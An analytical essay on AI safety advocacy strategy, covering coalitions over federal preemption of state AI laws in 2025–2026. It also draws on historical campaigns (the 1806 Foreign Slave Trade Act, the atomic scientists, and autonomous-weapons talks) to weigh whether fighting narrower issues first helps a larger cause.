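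Most bills, unlike budget bills, need 60 of the Senate's 100 members to end debate, so 41 senators can block them. In a hypothetical example, 45 senators oppose a bill that would preempt all state AI laws. Of these, 25 care mainly about children, 15 about states' rights and 5 about catastrophic risk. Real senators may care about all three.

| Who still opposes the bill | Senators | Can they block it? |
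|---|---|---|
| All three blocs | 45 | Yes |
| Everyone except the bloc of 5 | 40 | No |
| Everyone except the bloc of 15 | 30 | No |
| Everyone except the bloc of 25 | 20 | No |

The five senators are as necessary as the 25, since the coalition falls one vote short without them. This is encouraging for a small group, but it depends on a narrow margin. If six more senators opposed the bill because of its effect on musicians, the coalition would have 51 votes and would not need the five.

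The bill's sponsors can break the coalition by satisfying one of its three blocs. If they offer the 25 senators in the child-safety bloc a federal child-safety law and those senators accept, only 20 opponents remain and the bill passes. The other two blocs lose their state laws and get nothing in return.

Each bloc also has a reason to settle first if it expects its partners to settle. Once the 25 have left, the sponsors no longer need the other 20 and have no reason to offer them anything. The partners can promise each other not to settle separately, but nobody can enforce the promise.

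### The White House offer of June 2026

The Trump administration returned to preemption several times. Its December 2025 executive order aimed to curb state AI laws but spared those on child safety, and that exemption already separated the child-safety groups in the winning coalition from their allies.

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating to preempt some state AI laws in return for supporting bills that members of Congress wanted, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). Blackburn, who had sunk the moratorium, was leading the talks on the Senate side. Her office said the package would not be "blanket" preemption and would include KOSA, age-verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital copies of their voice and appearance.

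The package closely matched the coalition of 2025. Senator Blackburn had promised to protect "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities (*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from her office). Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that the June package let her claim to have covered three of them, leaving out only her complaint that AI models censor conservatives. Nothing reported in the package dealt with catastrophic risk. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a draft bill that did include duties for frontier developers four days before the talks became public, but Axios took the talks as a sign that their bill was no longer the likely vehicle for AI policy.

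The White House invited potential partners to discuss the trade, including three conservative organisations (among them the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation) and a nonpartisan network against sexual violence. Officials met separately with technology companies, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. No AI safety group appears in Zweifel-Keegan's account of either meeting.

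The child-safety advocates were interested but wanted a lot in return. One said they had asked for the GUARD Act, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill to keep AI companions away from children, according to *White House's new push to block state AI* (2026). They believed the plan would override most state laws on children and technology, and would support it only if Congress replaced those laws with strong federal rules on the same subjects. Some also asked for narrower preemption. Their main condition would have preserved legal protections for children but done nothing to protect SB 53, which is consistent with the invented example.

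The trade then ran into trouble. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that by late June, child-safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws and factions in the White House disagreed about how far preemption should go. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, had quoted Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies warning that he expected House leaders to strip out the substance and keep broad preemption with minimal standards for children. He also thought KOSA and the GUARD Act might pass both chambers if Congress separated them from the rest.

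On 29 June the House passed its own children's package by 267 votes to 117. Its version of KOSA had no duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms, and Blackburn would not accept the bill without one. Senate Democrats rejected the idea of a trade. "Preemption should not be a part of it, period," Blumenthal said, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). He wanted to keep the White House from allying with large technology companies on the issue.

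Blackburn and Cruz took the package to the Oval Office on 20 July but left without the president's endorsement (Duball 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). Two weeks later the Commerce Committee approved KOSA and several other children's bills as separate measures. McKinney (2026), in *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, credited the committee with separating the bills, although her organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, considers them a threat to free speech and privacy.

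KOSA's popularity helps to explain why its supporters did not make a deal. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 91 to 3 in 2024, and by August 2026 the bill had 75 co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Supporters had little reason to make concessions for Senate votes they already had. They still needed the House, which had not passed the 2024 version, and they might yet accept a deal if the White House could deliver the votes of House Republicans.

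The coalition held, but mostly for reasons safety advocates did not control. The president hesitated, the two chambers disagreed about a duty of care, and one group that might have left the coalition had good prospects on its own. The first of Stix and Maas's limits applies here, because child-safety groups and safety advocates had agreed in 2025 that states should keep their AI laws but had not settled which of those laws they would give up for a good enough federal one.

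### The Senate letter of 16 September 2026

By September the argument over state laws had moved to the bill that Cruz was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block dangerous models and override state AI laws. The draft amounted to offering safety advocates a deal similar to the one the White House had offered child-safety groups in June. The federal government would gain power over frontier AI, and in exchange the states would lose their freedom to regulate.

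Two days after Stan's article, twenty organisations and five individuals published the letter to Senate leaders that ARI hosts. About seven of the organisations work mainly on AI safety, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Common Sense Media, Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies focus mainly on young people and families. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen represent consumers. Most of the others, such as Common Cause and Issue One, work on democracy or the power of technology companies. The individuals included Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone.

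The signatories wanted federal law, at a minimum, to set binding government standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. The audits would cover even models that companies use only internally. The signatories objected in particular to giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

The alliance holds together because both groups want states to remain free to add their own laws. Common Sense Media has state laws on chatbots to defend, and Encode has SB 53. In the list of minimum demands, Encode left out whistleblower protections, which SB 53 contains, and Common Sense Media left out further rules on children's chatbots. Common Sense Media is a children's organisation and still signed a list that did not include its own subject, which is some evidence that it was not simply using the safety groups.

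The signatories agreed on a reason for audits as well as on the audits themselves, which is more than an incompletely theorized agreement requires. They all signed the statement that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". In 2023 Klein had described the people who worried about present harms as suspicious of that kind of talk. Three years later Common Cause and Consumer Reports signed the statement, probably more because of the summer's incidents than because of anything safety advocates had done for them on other bills.

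One weakness of the letter as the basis of a coalition is that its demand for government standards is close to the empty agreement Stix and Maas warned about. The signatories wanted standards that were "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" but did not say what the standards should require or which agency should write them. A fight over those details could still divide them. The demands for audits and for a federal floor are much easier to check against a bill.

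The other weakness is who is missing from the list of signatories. Musicians and the states helped beat the moratorium, but no musicians signed, and Bores is the only signatory from the states. The Institute for Family Studies is the only plainly conservative organisation on the list, and none of the conservative groups that Zweifel-Keegan names as guests at the White House in June signed. If a Republican administration wants to split the opposition again, it will probably start with groups that made no public promise in September.

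When the talks stalled two weeks later, Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement, as Everett and Gold reported. Little of this can be credited to the letter, because five days before the letter, Gold (2026) had already reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had concerns about the bill. The three main bills of December would all leave stronger state laws in place, as the signatories had asked. That may be due to the signatories' pressure, or only to the Democratic senators and governors who had been defending state laws since 2025.

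### Evidence on whether mixed coalitions win more often

Stix and Maas assumed, without testing it, that groups have much more influence on policy when they act together than when they act separately. Political scientists have tested a similar claim.

In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoffrey Lorenz used records of which organisations had taken a position on several thousand bills to study which ones get attention from committees in Congress, where most bills die without a hearing. A committee was more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from a wide range of industries and causes. The number of supporters and their campaign donations did not have the same effect. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can survive the later stages, and that support from groups that rarely agree is a sign that a bill can do so.

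This is encouraging for a small movement with modest funds, because it can add variety to a coalition even if it can't add size. But the bills Lorenz compared also differed in other ways. A bill that offends nobody will attract all kinds of supporters and be easy to pass, so some of the apparent benefit of variety may come from the content of the bills.

Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) studied lobbying on 50 issues in five European countries. Coalitions that combined different types of organisation, such as companies and campaign groups, did better on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but on obscure issues the advantage disappeared or reversed. Mixed coalitions take more effort to hold together because the partners have to bargain over what they say, and that effort seems worthwhile only when politicians are worried about how a decision will look to the public.

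If her result carries over to Washington, alliances are more useful to safety advocates now than in 2020, when hardly any voters were thinking about advanced AI. Advocates would also gain more from joining other groups in prominent fights, such as the one over preemption, than from joining them on technical rules that few people follow.

Neither study distinguishes between stopping a law and passing one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that policy usually stays as it is, so a coalition that only wants to prevent a change starts with an advantage. The 2025 alliance had that advantage because it was defending existing state powers. The September 2026 signatories want new federal standards, which are harder to win. KOSA, for example, has had support from both parties, bereaved parents and three-quarters of the Senate, but in two successive Congresses its sponsors have struggled to get the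 House to accept their version.

### Why some groups refuse

Some organisations that look like natural partners do not want the alliance. One is AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025), Müller and Spielkamp explained that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the way many people who worry about extinction decide what matters.

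That reasoning often starts from expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, then even a 1% chance of it outweighs any harm to people alive today, including harm from biased systems. Müller and Spielkamp concluded that the two sides can't deal with each other as equals, because "one framework is designed to override the other". They also thought that a focus on extinction suits AI companies, which can fund research on distant risks without changing the products they sell now.

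Incompletely theorized agreements are supposed to get around this kind of dispute by letting groups support the same policy for different reasons. AlgorithmWatch, for example, could support mandatory audits alongside people whose ethics it rejects. But how a partner ranks its concerns matters once someone offers a trade. A group that puts extinction above everything has a reason to give up, say, state laws against discrimination in hiring in exchange for strong rules on frontier AI. AlgorithmWatch can't know in advance that such a group would refuse.

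The September letter is a partial answer to the objection, since several safety groups publicly refused a trade of roughly this kind. But the draft was still far from a vote, and refusing would have been harder if a strong bill had needed only one more concession to pass. The objection also doesn't apply to every safety advocate. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years can work to prevent it for the sake of people already alive, without any calculation about future generations.

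Müller and Spielkamp made another argument that safety advocates could accept without changes. They suggested that human rights violations can weaken democracy, that weak democracies cooperate badly, and that countries that can't cooperate will fail to deal with existential threats. They admitted that this needs empirical research. If the argument is right, some of AlgorithmWatch's work is less peripheral to existential risk than it looks.

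Some people feel that the AI safety field does not represent them. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, trains people to make videos about AI safety. He told Transformer that a solution designed without people like him would not benefit him, and he questioned how its designers could know how he feels.

Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argued to Transformer that the effort is worth making anyway. He was responding to another critic, the commentator Anton Leicht, who fears that allies' causes would crowd extinction risk out of any law. McCoy argued that Congress will legislate on AI whatever safety advocates do, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the result. In his view, a persuasive argument can't match the industry's money unless its supporters join forces with people who have power of their own, such as workers,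 parents and neighbours of data centres.

The events of June 2026 partly support his view. The White House negotiated with organised groups that could influence Republican voters, and catastrophic risk was not part of the reported package. But those groups were bargaining for their own laws, which is also a reason to be cautious about his advice.

McCoy's argument also leaves open what AlgorithmWatch or a parents' group would gain from an alliance with safety advocates, who bring few voters. Safety advocates can offer technical knowledge, some money and, in a close vote, perhaps a handful of legislators. A smaller rights group might need that help, but KOSA's sponsors, who have 75 senators, may not need any of it.

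Groups with different concerns can sometimes help each other without forming an alliance. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute both urged the EU to cover general-purpose models in the AI Act, though the first was worried about very powerful systems and the second about bias and corporate power.

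## Campaigns that fought a narrower issue first

Campaigners have often fought for a limited measure hoping it would make a larger one easier to win. British opponents of the slave trade did this in 1806, as did American physicists after the Second World War, and opponents of autonomous weapons are still doing it. A limited win can train people, set a precedent or weaken an opponent, but how much it helps seems to depend on how closely the smaller fight resembles the larger one.

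### The Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806

In 1787 twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. They also wanted slavery to end, but decided not to demand that yet, over the objection of one member, Granville Sharp. Parliament clearly had the power to regulate British shipping, whereas a law against slavery would have interfered with planters' property and with colonial legislatures. The committee also hoped that planters who could not buy new captives would have to improve their treatment of the people they already held, and that slavery would then gradually decline.

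Even the slave trade was hard to end. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the House of Commons, lost his first vote in 1791 by 163 to 88. A year later the Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords did not agree. As late as 1805 the Commons rejected an abolition bill by seven votes.

James Stephen, a maritime lawyer who had worked in the Caribbean and married Wilberforce's sister, saw an opportunity in the war with France. British ships were supplying captives to foreign colonies that competed with Britain's own, and to territories that Britain had captured and might have to return when the war ended. A bill to stop this would deprive Britain's rivals of labour, so its supporters could defend it without making humanitarian arguments.

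In March 1806 the attorney general introduced a bill that barred British subjects from taking captives to foreign or captured colonies and from helping to equip foreign slave ships. Ministers presented it as a wartime measure, and Wilberforce kept quiet in the debates. Few members attended the final Commons vote, which it passed by 35 to 13. It became law in May and, by some estimates, ended two-thirds or more of the British slave trade.

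In June 1806 the foreign secretary, Charles James Fox, won a Commons resolution in favour of abolishing the slave trade by 114 votes to 15. The prime minister, Lord Grenville, introduced the abolition bill in January 1807 in the Lords, where earlier bills had failed. The Commons backed it in February by 283 to 16, and it became law in March.

Historians disagree about how much the 1806 Act contributed. Roger Anstey, in *The Atlantic Slave Trade and British Abolition* (1975), gave it a central role. He argued that Stephen and his friends had finally learned to appeal to the national interest. Once Parliament had ended most of the trade on those grounds, much less money was at stake, and abolitionists could openly attack the rest as unjust.

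Seymour Drescher doubted that the bill's purpose was hidden from anyone. In *Whose Abolition?* (1994), he stressed public pressure, which was still present in 1806. When some Manchester manufacturers petitioned against the bill, abolitionists in the town quickly answered with a petition of more than 2,000 names. Liverpool MP Banastre Tarleton complained in the Commons that abolitionists were now attacking indirectly. If the bill's opponents knew its purpose, its disguise can't explain much of its success.

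Other explanations give the act even less importance. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Caribbean planters were producing more sugar than they could sell, so they had less reason to want more captives. Drescher rejected this too, citing evidence that the slave colonies were still growing. Another explanation is the change of government after William Pitt died in January 1806. Pitt had favoured abolition but never made it government policy, whereas Grenville and Fox did.

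The history of the idea supports the last explanation. Wilberforce had proposed a ban on supplying foreign colonies more than a decade earlier. The Commons passed it in 1794, also in wartime, but the Lords rejected it. An even narrower law, which limited how many captives a ship could carry for its size, had passed in 1788, nineteen years before abolition. The difference in 1806 was that the government's leaders wanted such a measure to lead to abolition. The margin of 267 votes in 1807 also suggests that the abolition bill could have passed with much less help, although members may have been joining the winning side, as US senators did in the 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws.

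Still, several things carried over from one act to the next. Grenville's government had already backed a bill against part of the trade. Liverpool's slave merchants had lost much of the business they were defending. They had also lost some of their natural allies, because planters in Britain's older colonies gained when competitors could no longer buy captives from British ships.

The committee had hoped that slavery would then decline by itself, but it lasted in most British colonies until the 1830s. Ending it took a new campaign that began in 1823, a huge uprising in Jamaica and a reform of Parliament. The 1833 law paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and forced most of the people it freed to keep working for their former owners for several more years. Some of the earlier work helped. Stephen had pressed for official registers of enslaved people to stop smugglers from adding to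 their number, and the registers later supplied evidence of how many people were dying on sugar plantations. His son, a government lawyer, drafted the 1833 law.

The 1806 Act meets Jess Whittlestone's condition that a policy should serve its stated goal, since it did deprive rival colonies of labour. But it was not a peripheral measure, because it directly ended most of the slave trade that abolitionists wanted to end. The AI equivalent would be a national-security law that also stopped most dangerous training runs, which is very different from a bill on children's chatbots.

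### The atomic scientists and civilian control

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill on atomic energy. It would have given control to a part-time commission and a powerful administrator. Military officers could have held any of these posts, and scientists who broke the secrecy rules would have faced long prison terms. May planned one day of hearings and added a second after scientists protested.

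Many of the people who had built the bomb disliked the idea of working under the army in peacetime, but they also had the larger aim of international control of atomic weapons. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck had warned the government that other countries would soon learn to make atomic bombs, and that an arms race would follow unless they agreed to such control. Opponents of the May-Johnson bill thought the United States would find it harder to negotiate an agreement if its own programme looked military.

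The best-known scientists supported the bill at first, among them Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Oppenheimer wanted a domestic law quickly, partly because he thought a long fight over a better one would delay international talks. Colleagues who opposed the bill thought a bad domestic law would damage those talks.

Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the standard history of the movement, describes how the younger scientists went from their laboratories to Washington. They formed a federation, rented an office and explained nuclear physics to legislators and journalists. Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat, became chair of a new committee on atomic energy and chose the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. In December McMahon introduced a rival bill that gave control to full-time civilian commissioners.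 President Truman came to support McMahon's approach early in 1946.

This was the kind of free expert help that Hall and Deardorff's theory describes, and it went to an ally who badly needed it. But legislators listened to the scientists because they had built the bomb, not because they had helped with smaller bills. Senators in 2026 likewise paid attention to Jacob Coxon because he had worked at Anthropic.

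The scientists secured civilian control but lost on many other points. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while senators were still working on the bill. The senators tightened the rules on secrecy and added a committee through which the armed forces could follow the planned commission's work and object to it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August, set up a commission of five civilians. It also restricted almost all information about nuclear weapons and fuel, regardless of who discovered it, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the country.

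Efforts to put atomic energy under international control had meanwhile stalled. In March 1946, a group of advisers that included Oppenheimer proposed an international authority to own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June, adding that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

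The domestic victory had been meant to help here. Under the act, a later international arrangement would override any provisions that conflicted with it, but no arrangement on the scale the scientists wanted ever came. For nine months the federation put much of its effort into the domestic bill, while a small group of officials and advisers decided what the United States would offer the Soviet Union. The federation might otherwise have lobbied more on that offer, though this would probably not have changed the result. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, as David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), so there is little reason to think a better offer would have stopped him.

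The scientists' organisations, the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, are both still active. Scientists who had entered politics in 1945 later argued for limits on nuclear testing, and the main nuclear powers partly accepted these limits in a 1963 treaty.

The civilian commission they had fought for was less helpful. Under its control, the American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Brien McMahon was among the most determined advocates for the programme, and Truman sided with him. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The commission and its friendly committee in Congress also became the closed circle that promoted nuclear power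 until the 1970s, the case that Baumgartner and Jones studied.

The scientists had won the argument for civilian control, expecting civilians to be more restrained than generals. People working on AI policy have a similar debate about which department should house a regulator. The commission's history suggests that advocates should worry at least as much about the regulator's legal duties, since both the commission's members and its allies in Congress changed their minds once they saw the Soviet Union as the main danger.

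### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal for general AI

An autonomous weapon picks its own targets and attacks them without a further human decision. In 2013, campaign groups launched Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against such weapons. The Future of Life Institute took up the cause soon after it was founded to work on existential risks. It published an open letter by AI researchers in 2015 and released a short film in 2017, *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down politicians and students.

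Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, had the impression that many people who worried about existential risk thought the issue unimportant. In November 2020 he wrote an essay to persuade them otherwise. Jared Brown, who had argued on the institute's podcast that February for early policy work, commented on a draft.

Aguirre argued that governing these weapons would be both a rehearsal and a precedent for governing AGI, because the two problems have a lot in common:

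- Competitors have a natural and dangerous incentive to race.
- National governments will be involved in weapons and probably in AGI. Armed forces will be involved in weapons and may be in AGI.
- Secrecy is likely, and some information is dangerous to share.
- It is unclear who is responsible for what a system does.
- People may be unable to predict or control the system.
- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent.

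He thought that countries would have to build up the cooperation needed for AGI beforehand. International bodies that work on AI, such as the OECD, usually leave out military matters so that their members can agree more easily. Their members therefore get no practice at the hardest part, persuading rival powers to give up something that might help them in a war. A weapons treaty would provide that practice and show that countries can agree on which decisions people may hand over to machines.

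An army wants to know what its own autonomous weapon will do, but if the weapon has to fight other autonomous weapons, the enemy can exploit any predictable behaviour. Designers will therefore be under pressure to make it less predictable, and two such systems could escalate a clash faster than people can intervene. Aguirre thought the same tension might arise between any advanced AI systems in fierce competition.

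He considered weapons an unusually easy issue to start with. AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and few companies had much to lose.

Aguirre also thought the weapons were dangerous enough to deserve attention for their own sake. He guessed that a factory could make small killer drones for $100 each. If half of them failed, each death would cost $200, and he doubled that figure to cover delivery. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, far less than developing a nuclear weapon.

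His other argument was about escalation. Suppose a war between human soldiers would kill *N* people and have a probability *p* of leading to a nuclear war that kills *M* people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves the *N* lives but raises the probability to *q*. The expected number of deaths is *N* + *pM* with soldiers and *qM* with machines, so the machines are worse whenever *q* − *p* is greater than *N*/*M*. If *N* is 50,000 and *M* is a billion, the machines are worse if they raise the chance of nuclear war by more than one in 20,000.

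The result depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. If machines made escalation slightly less likely, say because fewer soldiers died in the first clashes and there was less to avenge, the case for them under the same formula would be even stronger.

### The objections to Aguirre's case

Aguirre's essay drew long replies online, some from people who shared his worries about AI. Several doubted that legislation would help at all. One critic thought that most regulation does more harm than good, because laws have to be simple, withstand lawyers looking for loopholes, and stay in place long after circumstances change. He had not seen the institute propose exact boundaries. Another pointed out that a rule requiring human involvement might achieve nothing if the human is an office worker who presses "confirm" without understanding what the system is doing.

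Aguirre replied that doing nothing is also a policy. Armed forces will adopt some rule on autonomous weapons whatever campaigners do, and certain rules, such as giving up a type of weapon, make sense for a country only if its rivals do the same. He thought arms-control treaties were the right comparison, and said that one of them, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, had done almost nothing but good. That example is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. But the treaty helped to make such weapons shameful, and most countries seem to have kept to it.

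Part of this dispute was about trust, which affects whether peripheral work earns influence. The critics feared that a pointless or badly designed weapons treaty would use up the goodwill of governments and companies, leaving safety advocates with less of it when they asked for rules on AGI. In their view, a group has to show that it won't push for bad legislation before it can be trusted with important legislation. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill was limited to a fixed amount, and he expected each agreement to make the next one easier. Neither side had evidence, and the answer probably depends on whether the first agreement works.

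The dangers were also disputed. A critic who had written about military technology pointed out that a $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres and that longer-range models cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, he added, and an attack would raise the alarm long before the drones had covered much ground. Wars involving states were then killing about 87,000 people a year, and he calculated that if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save some 650,000 lives over thirty years. He conceded that automation's effect on the risk of nuclear war mattered much more than these direct effects, though he thought Aguirre had exaggerated it.

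He also doubted that anyone would find such drones easy to build or useful. Small armed drones have since become ordinary weapons in Ukraine, so he was wrong about their usefulness. But attacking soldiers along a front line is still very different from the $40 million massacre Aguirre described.

The most important objection to treating a weapons treaty as a rehearsal for an AGI treaty is that the two problems may not be alike. One critic saw a more than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or profitable services, where a treaty about warfare would have little effect. Aguirre accepted that his case would be weaker in that scenario and said it made sense to plan for several. In 2026 the leading developers are companies that sell their models to the public, which is closer to the critic's scenario. Another reader observed that killer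 drones need much the same steering software that delivery companies and university laboratories are developing. Dangerous AGI work is also hard to separate from civilian work, so the two problems are alike in this respect, but the similarity gives little hope for either treaty.

### Geneva, November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members have agreed to ban blinding lasers and limit several other weapons. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. The treaty now has 128 members, which decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

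They held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Before it began, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries worldwide in favour of a legally binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign published a count of 98 supporting states there (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

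This large majority got very little. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, as Stanciuc (2026) described in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Russia's objections forced the delegates to hold much of the week's discussion informally. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recorded how the central sentence changed as supporters tried to find something that both countries would accept:

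| Stage of the talks | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Late on Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
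| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A group of government experts will report back in 2028. Nobody has decided whether the result will be binding, and any member can still veto it. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, and a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said it "could have been much worse", according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Max Tegmark, another founder of the Future of Life Institute, called it "an empty agreement" and blamed the consensus rule.

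The president described the task ahead in terms close to Aguirre's recommendation. He said states should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which they can merely regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). So the idea of treating different weapons differently has survived, even though the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions.

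Aguirre's judgement that weapons would be an easy place to start has not held up well. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Stanciuc noted that two EU diplomats had told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. One of Aguirre's critics predicted in 2020 that agreement would become harder as the weapons became more useful in battle, and this seems to have happened. The same could easily happen with general AI, in which case governments should try to agree before they know how much they would be giving up.

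Supporters of a treaty may now leave the convention and negotiate without the countries that object. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, and many of them destroyed their stocks. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such a treaty can still stigmatize a weapon, but it would be poor preparation for negotiating an agreement on AGI, because an agreement without the United States and China would exclude most of the leading developers.

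### What Trump and Xi agreed

During the Geneva talks, the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He considered the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

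If his account is right, the two countries whose cooperation matters most for AGI have accepted in principle something close to what the weapons campaign has wanted since 2013. But this is one official's description of a conversation, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Bessent's wording is also vague. He did not say what makes a military action "major", and a commander who approves a campaign in the morning and leaves a thousand drones to choose their targets in the afternoon has arguably been involved. Aguirre's critic saw the same weakness in the man who presses "confirm". An earlier agreement was narrower but clearer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this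 in its published summary of the meeting.

There is little sign that the Geneva talks influenced either agreement. American officials were resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons the same week Bessent praised the understanding with China. Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The campaign may have made "human control" a familiar phrase that both leaders could use without giving anything up, but leaders worried about AI could also have thought of it themselves.

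The order of events also fits poorly with the rehearsal argument. Aguirre expected countries to practise on weapons and then move on to more general AI. But in September 2026, two months before the Geneva conference, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Governments are dealing with both subjects at once, and the two most important ones have made at least as much progress on general AI incidents as on a weapons treaty. Their agreement came after years of stalemate in Geneva, which is also some evidence against the critics' fear that an unsuccessful weapons campaign would use up the goodwill needed for AI.

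The Future of Life Institute has gone on to work on frontier AI, and its staff must have learned something about diplomacy and public campaigning from their years of work on weapons. But the institute was founded to work on existential risk, so the weapons campaign doesn't explain why it works on frontier AI, and nobody has shown that officials listen to it more because of that campaign.

### Why three famous cases prove little

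People remember the abolition of the slave trade because it succeeded. If 100 campaigns start with a limited measure, 100 demand everything at once, and ten of each eventually win, a historian who studies only the winners will find ten that started small. The historian can then tell a convincing story about how each early victory prepared the way, and the story might be true of some of them. But a new campaign would have the same one-in-ten chance with either approach, which the historian could learn only by counting the campaigns that failed.

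The three campaigns here are not quite so one-sided, since the atomic scientists failed to get international control and the weapons campaign has yet to get a treaty. They can still disprove sweeping claims. Parliament abolished the slave trade within a year of restricting it, so a partial measure does not always drain energy from a larger cause. The arms race that followed civilian control of atomic energy shows that one victory does not always lead to the next.

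These cases can't show how often fighting a narrower issue first helps a campaign later, or even that it was decisive in the most successful one. Grenville's government might have abolished the slave trade in 1807 without the act of 1806. Historians have the parliamentary debates, petitions and private letters to work from, and they have still disagreed about this for half a century, so an AI group should not be very confident in crediting its latest success to an earlier bill.

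All three fights were closer to the campaigners' main concern than a chatbot bill is to extinction risk. The slave trade to foreign colonies made up most of the British slave trade, control of American atomic energy was part of controlling the bomb, and Aguirre thought autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe by themselves. If anything, these cases favour work on measures close to the main danger. They provide very little evidence about whether policymakers would listen to someone on extinction because that person had spent years helping with parental notices.

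A fairer test would start with campaigns that had not yet won or lost, as Baumgartner and his colleagues did for *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Researchers could do the same with movements that have to choose between a limited demand and a larger one, including some, such as the climate movement, that may have been harmed by taking on other causes. But they would need to follow these movements for much longer than that study's four years. Forty-six years passed between the London committee's first meeting and the law that ended slavery in most of the empire.

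## What side issues cost in focus, credibility and partisan labelling

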